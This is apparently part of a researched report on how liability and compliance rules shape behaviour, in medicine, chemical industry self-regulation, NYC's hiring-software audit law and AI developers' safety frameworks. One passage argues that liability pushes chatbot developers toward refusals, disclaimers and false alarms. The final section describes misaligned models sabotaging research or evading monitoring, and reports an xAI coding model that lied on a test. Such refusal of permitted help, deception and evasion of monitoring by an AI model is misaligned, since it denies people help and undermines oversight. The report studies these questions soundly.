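In a study of births in military families, fear of liability seems to have made doctors operate slightly less, which suggests that it doesn't always lead to more treatment. The follow-up study, published by Frakes and Gruber in 2020, looked at 1,016,606 births. Caesarean sections were about 4% more common where doctors were immune from lawsuits, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* (2020).

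Gruber's explanation was that doctors who worry about "errors of commission" may treat less. A scan protects a doctor against an error of omission, such as missing a tumour. An obstetrician can be blamed for operating or for waiting, because patients sue over operations that went wrong and over operations that came too late. Which choice is safer for the doctor depends on what patients and juries tend to blame, and that may vary between places. In Jena and colleagues' Florida data, obstetricians who performed more caesareans had fewer malpractice incidents afterwards, which would suggest an incentive to operate more.

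The 4% doesn't show who received better care. Some of the additional operations may have been unnecessary, in which case liability had been protecting mothers from them, and others may have prevented injuries. The study does establish that a prediction about defensive behaviour has to start with the particular error people fear.

### When the law changes the standard

A damage cap makes a lawsuit cheaper to lose but doesn't change the doctor's duties. Voluntary AI guidance that gains legal force, by contrast, changes what a court expects. The closest medical parallel is the decline of the locality rule, under which juries compared a doctor with colleagues in the same community. States gradually replaced that rule with a national standard of care.

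*The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) found that doctors followed the new standard. After a state adopted it, the gap between the state's rates of various treatments and tests and the national rates shrank by 30 to 50%. Use rose where it had been below the national average and fell where it had been above it. Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes, Frank and Seabury, 2015) found a similar convergence in rates of surgery, which was stronger in rural counties.

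These results are good evidence that a legal standard can change professional behaviour on a large scale. They also suggest that a standard can make practice more uniform without making it better, at least by the health measures Frakes had in 2013.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, returned to the question with more direct measures of the quality of care, such as avoidable hospitalisations, which are admissions that good outpatient care should have prevented. They separated states whose figures had been worse than the national average, where a national standard required more of doctors, from states whose figures had been better, where it arguably required less. They also estimated the effect of damage caps. The table gives their estimates as percentage changes, and a fall is an improvement in every row.

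| Measure | After a damage cap | National standard, states that began worse than average | National standard, states that began better than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths, selected conditions | +0.8 | −7.6 | +5.2 |
| Avoidable hospitalisations | +0.3 | −47.4 | −1.4 |
| Avoidable hospitalisations, counting only those where doctors have little choice about admission | −0.5 | −54.5 | −1.1 |
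| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2 | −12.6 | −4.3 |
| Preventable delivery complications | −1.2 | −40.3 | +11 |

Damage caps had very little effect. Care improved on every measure where the law required more of doctors. Where it required less, most measures hardly changed, although delivery complications rose by 11%. Hospital deaths also rose, but mostly before the law changed, so the law was probably not the cause.

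Some of these improvements look too large to come from a change in a rule of evidence. When Frakes and Jena added controls and allowed for each state's own trend, the drop in avoidable hospitalisations shrank from 47% to 22%. Only fourteen jurisdictions adopted national standards between 1980 and 1999, and a state that starts with unusually bad figures may improve anyway. They checked the years before each change and found no sign that the gap was already closing. In the published article, Frakes and Jena (2016) write more cautiously that quality "may improve" under higher legal standards for doctors.

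Frakes and Jena think the contrast arises because malpractice law mostly defers to medical custom. If doctors collectively set the standard, enforcing it more harshly mainly makes it less certain how a jury will interpret it. A doctor who wants to be safe then has to guess what more to do, whereas she can learn what to do from a higher standard. Frakes and Jena suspect that this information, more than fear, explains the improvement. They haven't proved it, but if they are right, good guidance might achieve much of the benefit without the threat of a lawsuit.

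### Does liability also protect patients?

The best evidence that fear of lawsuits prevents injuries comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which found that preventable injuries in hospitals increased after states capped noneconomic damages. Nora Freeman Engstrom describes the working paper in *Big Data and Deterrence* (Jotwell, 2015). Zabinski and Black compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that had no caps during the period. A broad range of preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15% in the states with caps.

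The rise was gradual, so research that stops soon after a reform could miss it. Most of the additional mistakes weren't fatal, so studies of death rates would miss them too. But the injury counts come from incomplete hospital billing records, and Zabinski and Black accept that something else may have changed in the five states. The result is also surprising because, as Engstrom points out, only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, so the legal threat to a careless doctor is weak to begin with.

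These findings are hard to reconcile with Frakes and Jena's. For each of the five measures in the table, their estimates make it unlikely that caps worsened care by more than about 7%. But the two teams studied different periods and mostly different injuries, so both could be right. Obstetric research is also mixed. Frakes and Jena cite Iizuka (2013), who found more delivery complications after two other reforms but not after caps on noneconomic damages, which probably reduce liability pressure the most.

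Most of the wider evidence suggests that liability risk has no effect on patient outcomes. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that grouping subtle legal reforms with other measures of risk, such as insurance premiums, may have biased the review toward finding no effect. Doctors often misunderstand the law in their own state, so a small reform may not change their behaviour even if a large one would.

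When doctors have less reason to fear lawsuits, patients do about the same in most of these studies and worse in Zabinski and Black's. If that fear harmed patients on balance, they should do better. Fear leads doctors to order care with little or no measurable benefit, but researchers haven't shown that the extra care leaves patients sicker overall.

That conclusion is incomplete because deaths and readmissions don't capture an unneeded biopsy or a month of worry after a false alarm. Unnecessary tests can also harm someone outside the comparison by taking up a scanner that person is waiting for. The data also barely cover patients whom doctors turned away.

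### Would AI companies react like doctors?

The effect of liability depends partly on what people can sue over. A doctor has a duty to diagnose her patient, so she can be sued for missing a tumour. But a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot usually has no legal duty to answer a stranger's question, and lawsuits like the one against Character Technologies concern what a chatbot said. The developer therefore has more to fear from a harmful answer than from an unhelpful one, and refusing is an easy way to protect itself. In this respect the developer resembles the obstetrician who operates less. The likely harm is that people go without help, which is the harm medical research has measured least.

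The maker of a tool that looks for tumours has the opposite incentive. If the tool misses a cancer, the patient may sue the hospital, the radiologist and the manufacturer. If it flags a harmless shadow, the hospital pays for the follow-up and the patient has the biopsy. The manufacturer can protect itself by setting the tool to flag more, much as a doctor does by ordering an extra scan. The same negligence law could therefore make one AI product hold back too much and another raise too many alarms.

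An AI company also pays for its own testing and documentation, whereas an insurer pays for a doctor's extra tests. That should discourage the most expensive precautions and favour ones that burden other people, such as disclaimers, refusals and false alarms. A person who gets a useless answer from a chatbot notices at once and can try a competitor, while a patient rarely knows that a scan was unnecessary. But the risk of losing customers doesn't help people who never chose the system, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects.

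Insurance may reduce AI companies' fear of liability less than it reduces doctors', at least for now. Most doctors have malpractice cover, which leaves them to fear the time and distress of being sued. AI companies can't count on the same protection. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm from generative AI in general liability policies. A company without cover has to pay the full judgment itself, until it runs out of money. It would have more reason than an insured doctor to be both careful and defensive.

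An AI company's choice about how far to protect itself also affects more people than a doctor's. Thousands of doctors each make their own choice, and a patient who meets an overcautious one can ask for a second opinion. A developer makes one decision about how its model behaves, which applies to every user within a day. Even an effect as small as the 5% in military hospitals would matter more if it came from a single decision that nobody could appeal.

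The research on national standards is more encouraging for people who want to give AI frameworks legal force, because it suggests that professionals do follow a standard that courts apply, and that the worst performers improve most when it requires more of them. But those standards concerned the treatment of patients, and a national standard required doctors in poorly performing states to practise as well as doctors elsewhere. Much of the AI RMF concerns assessment and documentation, so if AI companies converged on it as doctors did on national practice, the main result might be similar documents. If courts relied on industry custom instead, Frakes and Jena's argument implies that liability would add little, because the companies would be setting their own standard.

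### Blame for overruling an AI

Doctors who use AI have a new reason to fear liability, because the software leaves a record of its advice. In *Public vs Physician Views of Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Khullar and colleagues (2021) surveyed the public and physicians about errors in care that involves AI. About 66% of the public thought the physician should be responsible, compared with 57% of physicians, who were more inclined than the public to hold the vendor liable. Since jurors are drawn from the public, doctors have some reason to worry that they will be blamed.

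*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors might judge these cases. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four stories in which an AI system recommends a treatment, a physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. The AI recommended standard care in two of the stories and nonstandard care in the other two. When it recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, they did not judge the physician less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care than for accepting it.

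Some legal scholars had expected doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, because departing from standard care on a machine's advice seemed legally risky. The experiment gives less support to that fear. It suggests that jurors care whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. A doctor who has good reason to depart from both standard care and the AI's advice may face the greatest risk of liability, even if her judgement is better for that patient.

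In a newer experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), US adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About 50% sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleed, compared with about 73% when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%.

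Participants in both experiments read short stories online. They heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many real cases a doctor would lose. The experiments also did not observe how doctors respond. But they point to a clear incentive: a radiologist who thinks the AI has raised a false alarm has reason to order another test, because dismissing the alarm would create evidence against her. The patient and the insurer bear the cost of that test, just as they did before hospitals had AI.

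Bernstein and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to tell some participants how often the AI's alarms were false. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from about 73% to 49%, roughly the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case.

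## Does following safety rules to the letter reduce harm?

A doctor who fears a lawsuit orders another scan, and a company or hospital with the same fear tends to write a policy, put someone in charge of it and keep records. Researchers have measured what happened to people under several safety programs that prompted this kind of response. One program cut injuries, a few had no detectable effect, and at least one may have left people breathing dirtier air than they would have without it.

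### How box-ticking starts

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating but gave them little detail about how to comply. Many responded by setting up grievance procedures, equal-opportunity offices and written policies. *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, discusses two papers on these responses by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. It recounts that employers reacted in many ways, and that the reactions that spread were those that symbolised effort. Researchers call the result symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible signs of compliance without changing its underlying conduct.

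A grievance procedure may stop a good deal of discrimination if the person running it can discipline a manager. But outsiders can see that a procedure exists far more easily than they can see whether it works, so the employer gets most of the credit as soon as it sets one up.

Courts can also come to accept the symbol. Workplace structures first became signs of compliance inside companies, and judges then adopted the same view. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call this "legal endogeneity", where judges take their idea of compliance from the organisations they judge.

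*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined federal discrimination rulings from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on their antidiscrimination policies and procedures without examining them. This deference may not have caused all of those wins, since some judges may have already decided for the employer and cited the policy because it was convenient. Still, when judges didn't check whether a policy was followed, an employee could lose because of a policy that nobody at the company followed.

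*The Audit Society*, a 1997 book by the accounting scholar Michael Power on the spread of auditing through British public life, describes the problem from the auditor's side. An auditor can't watch everything a large organisation does, so she examines its controls, such as whether a procedure exists and whether someone signed the form. The organisation learns what she checks and arranges its work to produce that evidence. An auditor can read a hospital's hand-washing log in an hour, but watching the sinks would take weeks, so a ward that wants a good report will put its effort into the log. Power relied more on cases and reasoning than on measured outcomes, so his book explains how an audit can miss what matters but not how often this happens.

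In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", which is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as audits and risk assessments, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mostly a performance, which may prevent injuries but also has other purposes. A critical blog post, *Smoke Screen Safety*, lists the four kinds of safety work they describe. Three are affirming that the organisation values safety, proving it to outsiders, and setting and following rules. The fourth, changing the work environment, is the only one that alters the place where people get hurt.

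Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on the other three kinds and often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. Rae, Provan and others call procedures that pile up without making operations safer "safety clutter". They pile up because a manager who adds a form after an accident looks responsible, while one who deletes a form may be blamed for the next accident.

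Dekker is a leading figure in the New View, a school of safety research. In *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), Dominic Cooper objects that nobody has published peer-reviewed evidence that the school's ideas work in practice. Watching a safety manager fill in a pointless form shows that it wastes her time, but not that dropping the form would make anyone safer.

### Chemical companies without an inspector

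In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's main US trade association had responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set out activities but left the results to each company. For example, a member had to reduce its waste continually, but it chose how much and how, and King and Lenox note that using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the company had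 to verify it. The trade association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The AI RMF similarly describes activities, lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and has no inspector.

To measure the program's effect, King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions each plant reported to the US government with the emissions they predicted from its size and branch of the industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for fixed differences between companies. That test was weak because few companies had joined or left. King and Lenox are therefore cautious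 about claiming that the program slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

Over the same years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Lenox credited the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A simple before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look like a success.

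Companies that join such a program may differ from the rest in ways that no dataset records. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose a company joins because of local pressure over its plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana then also belongs to a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that plants owned by members released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so membership set members' plants back by roughly four years.

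The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and a rise of 7 to 9% in several. The method also assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't help it clean up another. Neither the draft nor the later version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

Promising to pollute less could lead a company to pollute more. King and Lenox suggest that membership in a shared program can make careless companies look like careful ones. After an accident, a member can also cite the program as evidence that it wasn't negligent. If membership brings a company fewer inspections and boycotts, it faces less pressure to clean up.

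The same program seems to have made accidents less common. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A different method gave an estimate of only 0.66, though even that would save about $180 million a year. One possible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the pollution drifts onto other people, so a company might take the safety codes seriously but treat the pollution code as public relations.

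The obvious remedy was to use outside checkers. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King says that effective programs include impartial evaluation and that the more successful ones often use third parties. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents either. These results fit Power's argument because the certifiers audited companies' management systems.

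### Why a checklist worked in eight hospitals and not in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud in three stages, before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are as basic as confirming the patient's identity. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%.

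Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used surgical safety checklists, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 on.

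The fall in deaths could still be real. The margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the fall is real, a drop of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 60 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients in the later period. But Ontario's figures rule out anything like the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

Differences between the patients may be part of the explanation. Six in ten Ontario patients had same-day surgery, compared with one in ten in the original eight hospitals, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Even in the original study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries (from 0.9% to 0.6%) wasn't statistically significant.

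The original hospitals also had more help than the Ontario hospitals. Each had a local project leader and the support of its administration. The researchers told each leader where the hospital's practice was weak, supplied a training video and visited in person. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran an educational program, but the province did not require formal team training.

Alternatively, the original study may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, and staff who know that researchers are counting their mistakes may take more care with or without a checklist. A randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals makes that explanation less convincing. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, found fewer complications and shorter stays, and some reduction in deaths. But the wider evidence is mixed. *Postoperative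 Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports that complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them, and deaths in 4 of 18.

Ontario's reported compliance is also questionable. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted it at the time, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014). In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 operations in a Copenhagen operating room with the electronic records in which a nurse ticks off each checklist item. Teams completed an average of 89% of the items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item on the video only if someone said it aloud, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. In half of the operations, the pause before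 the first cut lasted about 40 seconds or less. A Belgian team found a similar gap and wondered whether habit had turned the checklist into what Turley and Brindle (2026) call "obedient tick-boxing" in *Mining the Gap*.

Outside monitoring can make staff use a surgical checklist more. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a trial in a single academic surgical suite. The suite monitored its operating rooms by video and gave staff in randomly chosen rooms real-time feedback. Checklist use rose sharply from a low level in both groups, and it rose more in the rooms with feedback.

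None of this is good evidence that the Ontario mandate hurt anyone. Some complications did become more common, including blood clots in deep veins, which rose from 0.03% to 0.07% of patients. But Urbach and colleagues compared so many outcomes that a few would probably have changed by chance. The mandate seems to have had a small benefit at most, and may only have wasted staff effort on filling in checklists.

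### Antibiotics within four hours

A target can do more damage when staff have to treat patients differently to meet it. In the early 2000s Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began scoring hospitals on how many pneumonia patients received an antibiotic within four hours of arriving. Houck and colleagues reported in 2004 that, in Medicare records, 11.6% of patients treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. This gave the target some support, but nobody had assigned patients to fast or slow treatment, so the faster hospitals may have been better overall.

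Pneumonia can be hard to tell apart from heart failure or bronchitis in a crowded emergency department. The score counted only patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia, so a doctor who waited for a clearer X-ray would fail if the patient turned out to have it, while giving antibiotics to someone with heart failure didn't affect the score. The easiest way to do well was to give antibiotics early to almost anyone who might have pneumonia. Patients who didn't need them could suffer an allergic reaction or a dangerous gut infection, and the wrong diagnosis could delay the right treatment.

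Some doctors do seem to have responded this way. At one hospital, Kanwar and colleagues found that the final diagnosis confirmed pneumonia in about 76% of patients admitted with that diagnosis in 2003, but only 59% in 2005, after the target was introduced. Deaths did not change significantly. But Friedberg and colleagues found no general rise in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use in a national sample of about 13,000 emergency visits. The damage may have been limited to the hospitals that tried hardest to raise their scores. Medicare and the Joint Commission extended the limit to six hours and later dropped the measure.

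### Did fewer readmissions mean more deaths?

Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010, which cuts Medicare payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days. The penalties began in October 2012 and can now reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. At first they covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

A hospital can reduce readmissions by planning discharges better and phoning patients to check that they are taking their medicine. It can also reduce them by sending a returning patient home from the emergency department when she needs a bed, or by keeping her overnight "under observation", which doesn't count as an admission. A patient who dies at home doesn't count as a readmission either, so her death affects the measure the same way a good recovery does.

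Readmissions fell, but the official figures overstated the drop. Around the time the program began, a change in billing rules let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. Patients then looked sicker on paper, which lowered hospitals' adjusted readmission rates. Ody and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the billing change accounted for about half of the apparent improvement.

The dispute about deaths began in earnest in 2018, when Wadhera and colleagues published a study of about 8 million Medicare hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. Among heart failure patients, deaths within 30 days of discharge were already rising before the program, by 0.27 percentage points from one period to the next. The increase was 0.49 points after Congress passed the law and 0.52 points after the penalties began. Deaths among pneumonia patients had been stable, then began to rise. Most of the additional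 deaths were among patients who had not returned to hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were keeping out people who needed care. Deaths after heart attacks did not follow this pattern.

Khera and colleagues used much the same records and reached a different conclusion the same year. They also found that deaths after discharge had risen, from 7.4% to 9.2% of heart failure patients between 2006 and 2014. But the rise had begun before the program, and they found no change in the trend when Congress passed the law or when the penalties started.

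Much of the disagreement is about whether to count deaths from admission or from discharge. Deaths inside hospitals were falling over these years. If a hospital keeps a very ill man alive long enough to go home and he dies there a week later, deaths after discharge go up even though nobody treated him worse. Counting from admission avoids this problem. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties. That makes it less likely that the program killed many people, but better care in hospital could have hidden some harm after discharge. It remains unproven that the program raised deaths, and it doesn't seem to have saved lives either.

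### Random inspections in California

The best evidence against the idea that safety rules are mostly for show comes from California's workplace safety agency, which chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In a 2012 study in *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. Those workplaces may have more injuries than average even if the inspections help. They may also improve afterwards only because a bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

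Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with uninspected ones, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales, or that inspected companies were more likely to close. They took their injury data from workers' compensation claims, which are harder for an employer to adjust than its own accident log.

Both groups of employers were under the same safety rules, so the study measures the effect of sending an inspector who can issue fines, not the effect of having rules. Since enforcement reduced injuries, at least some of the rules must have been worth following. But the result doesn't show which ones, and the inspections would have left any pointless rules in place alongside the useful ones.

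### Why some programs worked

| Program | What the checkers examined | Who checked | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | Management practices | The company | Expulsion, never used | Probably more pollution, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Management systems | Outside certifiers | Expulsion, in principle | No detectable change |
| Ontario checklists | Reported use of the list | The hospital | Bad publicity | No significant change |
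| Four-hour antibiotics | Time to first dose | Medicare and the Joint Commission, from hospital records | Bad publicity | More misdiagnosis in at least one hospital |
| Readmissions program | Returns within 30 days | Medicare, from its bills | Up to 3% of payments | Fewer readmissions, disputed effect on deaths |
| California inspections | The workplace | State inspectors | Fines | 9.4% fewer injuries |

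The six programs differ in too many ways to prove which feature made the difference, but they are evidence against some simple explanations. Outside checking wasn't enough for Responsible Care, because the certifiers looked at management systems. An inspector in California could look for hazards that directly cause injuries, such as a saw without a guard.

Sanctions weren't enough either. The readmissions program carried large financial penalties, yet its effect on patients is among the hardest to interpret. Penalties make people try harder to meet a target by whatever means it allows, so they help when the easiest way to meet it also protects someone. Under the four-hour rule, the easiest way was to treat people for a disease they might not have.

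A target close to the outcome is harder to game, but it can still be gamed. Readmissions reflect patients' health much more closely than signed forms do, yet a hospital can lower its readmissions by refusing a bed to someone who needs one. An injury claim filed with an insurer is harder to suppress.

Two of the apparent successes had neither an outside inspector nor a real penalty. The surgical teams in the original checklist study had leaders who wanted the checklist to work, and chemical companies had their own reasons to prevent explosions. Enforcement probably matters most where the harm falls on somebody else, as it does with pollution or hiring software.

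## Do AI firms comply in substance or on paper?

Employers have little reason of their own to check hiring software for bias, since any harm falls on applicants. New York City began requiring such checks in July 2023, under Local Law 144. That law and the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves provide the best evidence of how AI companies comply. But nearly all of this evidence concerns documents, such as whether a company published an audit or kept a written promise. Hardly any of it measures harm to people, so it can show that compliance was empty much more easily than that it was harmful.

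### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job candidates. An employer that uses a covered tool for jobs in the city must hire an independent auditor to test it for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could satisfy it by publishing a ratio of 0.3, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

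For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, the counts were 14 and 12.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own hiring fits this description, so we can't conclude from these numbers that about 95% of these employers broke the law.

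An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have a damaging report it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations and call the problem "null compliance", because an outsider can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

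The students did not submit applications, so their search would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. Employers that recruit Cornell graduates may also behave differently from those hiring for warehouses or restaurants.

The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but people who work in the audit industry said in interviews for a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

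Keeping a bad audit private can make financial sense. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for breaking the law at $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing bias could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more. The law therefore exposes an employer that publishes evidence of bias to more legal risk than one that withholds it. If employers withhold bad results, applicants who read the published audits may also think hiring software is fairer than it is.

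The city was unlikely to catch secretive employers because its enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer used. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Langley (2026), writing for a firm in the bias-audit business, reports in *NYC Local Law 144* that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. So at least some of the employers' silence probably hid violations. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*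 (Timko and Schmidt).

The law may also have changed hiring by discouraging employers from using the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using it altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

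An employer that complies with the law by replacing a biased tool with human recruiters makes hiring fairer if the recruiters are less biased than the tool, and less fair if they are more biased. No law requires employers to disclose bias among their human reviewers, so the public can't compare them with the tools. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

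### Did OpenAI break its own rule?

The companies that build the most capable models have even more discretion than New York's employers, because they both write and interpret the rules. Since January 2026, however, California has been able to enforce those rules under SB 53. A dispute that began a month later could become the first test of this power.

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating, because the company couldn't rule out that the model could automate serious attacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that this rating required.

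The rule at issue is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that shows what each rating triggers. One column lists the safeguards OpenAI must have for a model rated High in cybersecurity, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model inside OpenAI. (A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or evading monitoring.) That column contains no further condition. The column beside it, which describes the risk, mentions models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them.

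In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence this one did. But it admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, according to a spokesperson, internal experts had confirmed the result and the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

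Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

The framework's wording supports the critics' reading. It lists a model's lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI could make in a safeguards report, the document that explains why its protections are good enough. If that argument belongs in the report, it's an odd reason for not needing one. OpenAI's reading does explain why the description of the risk mentions autonomy, and it may well be what the company meant all along. But OpenAI concedes in the system card that its internal monitoring, which reviewed activity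 only after the fact, would not have been adequate for such a report.

California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether the state was investigating. The complaint was about a broken promise, and the critics did not allege that the missing safeguards had injured anyone.

Gallagher, a writer for the Midas Project, says in the essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that other developers have also read their own rules narrowly. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, arguing that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

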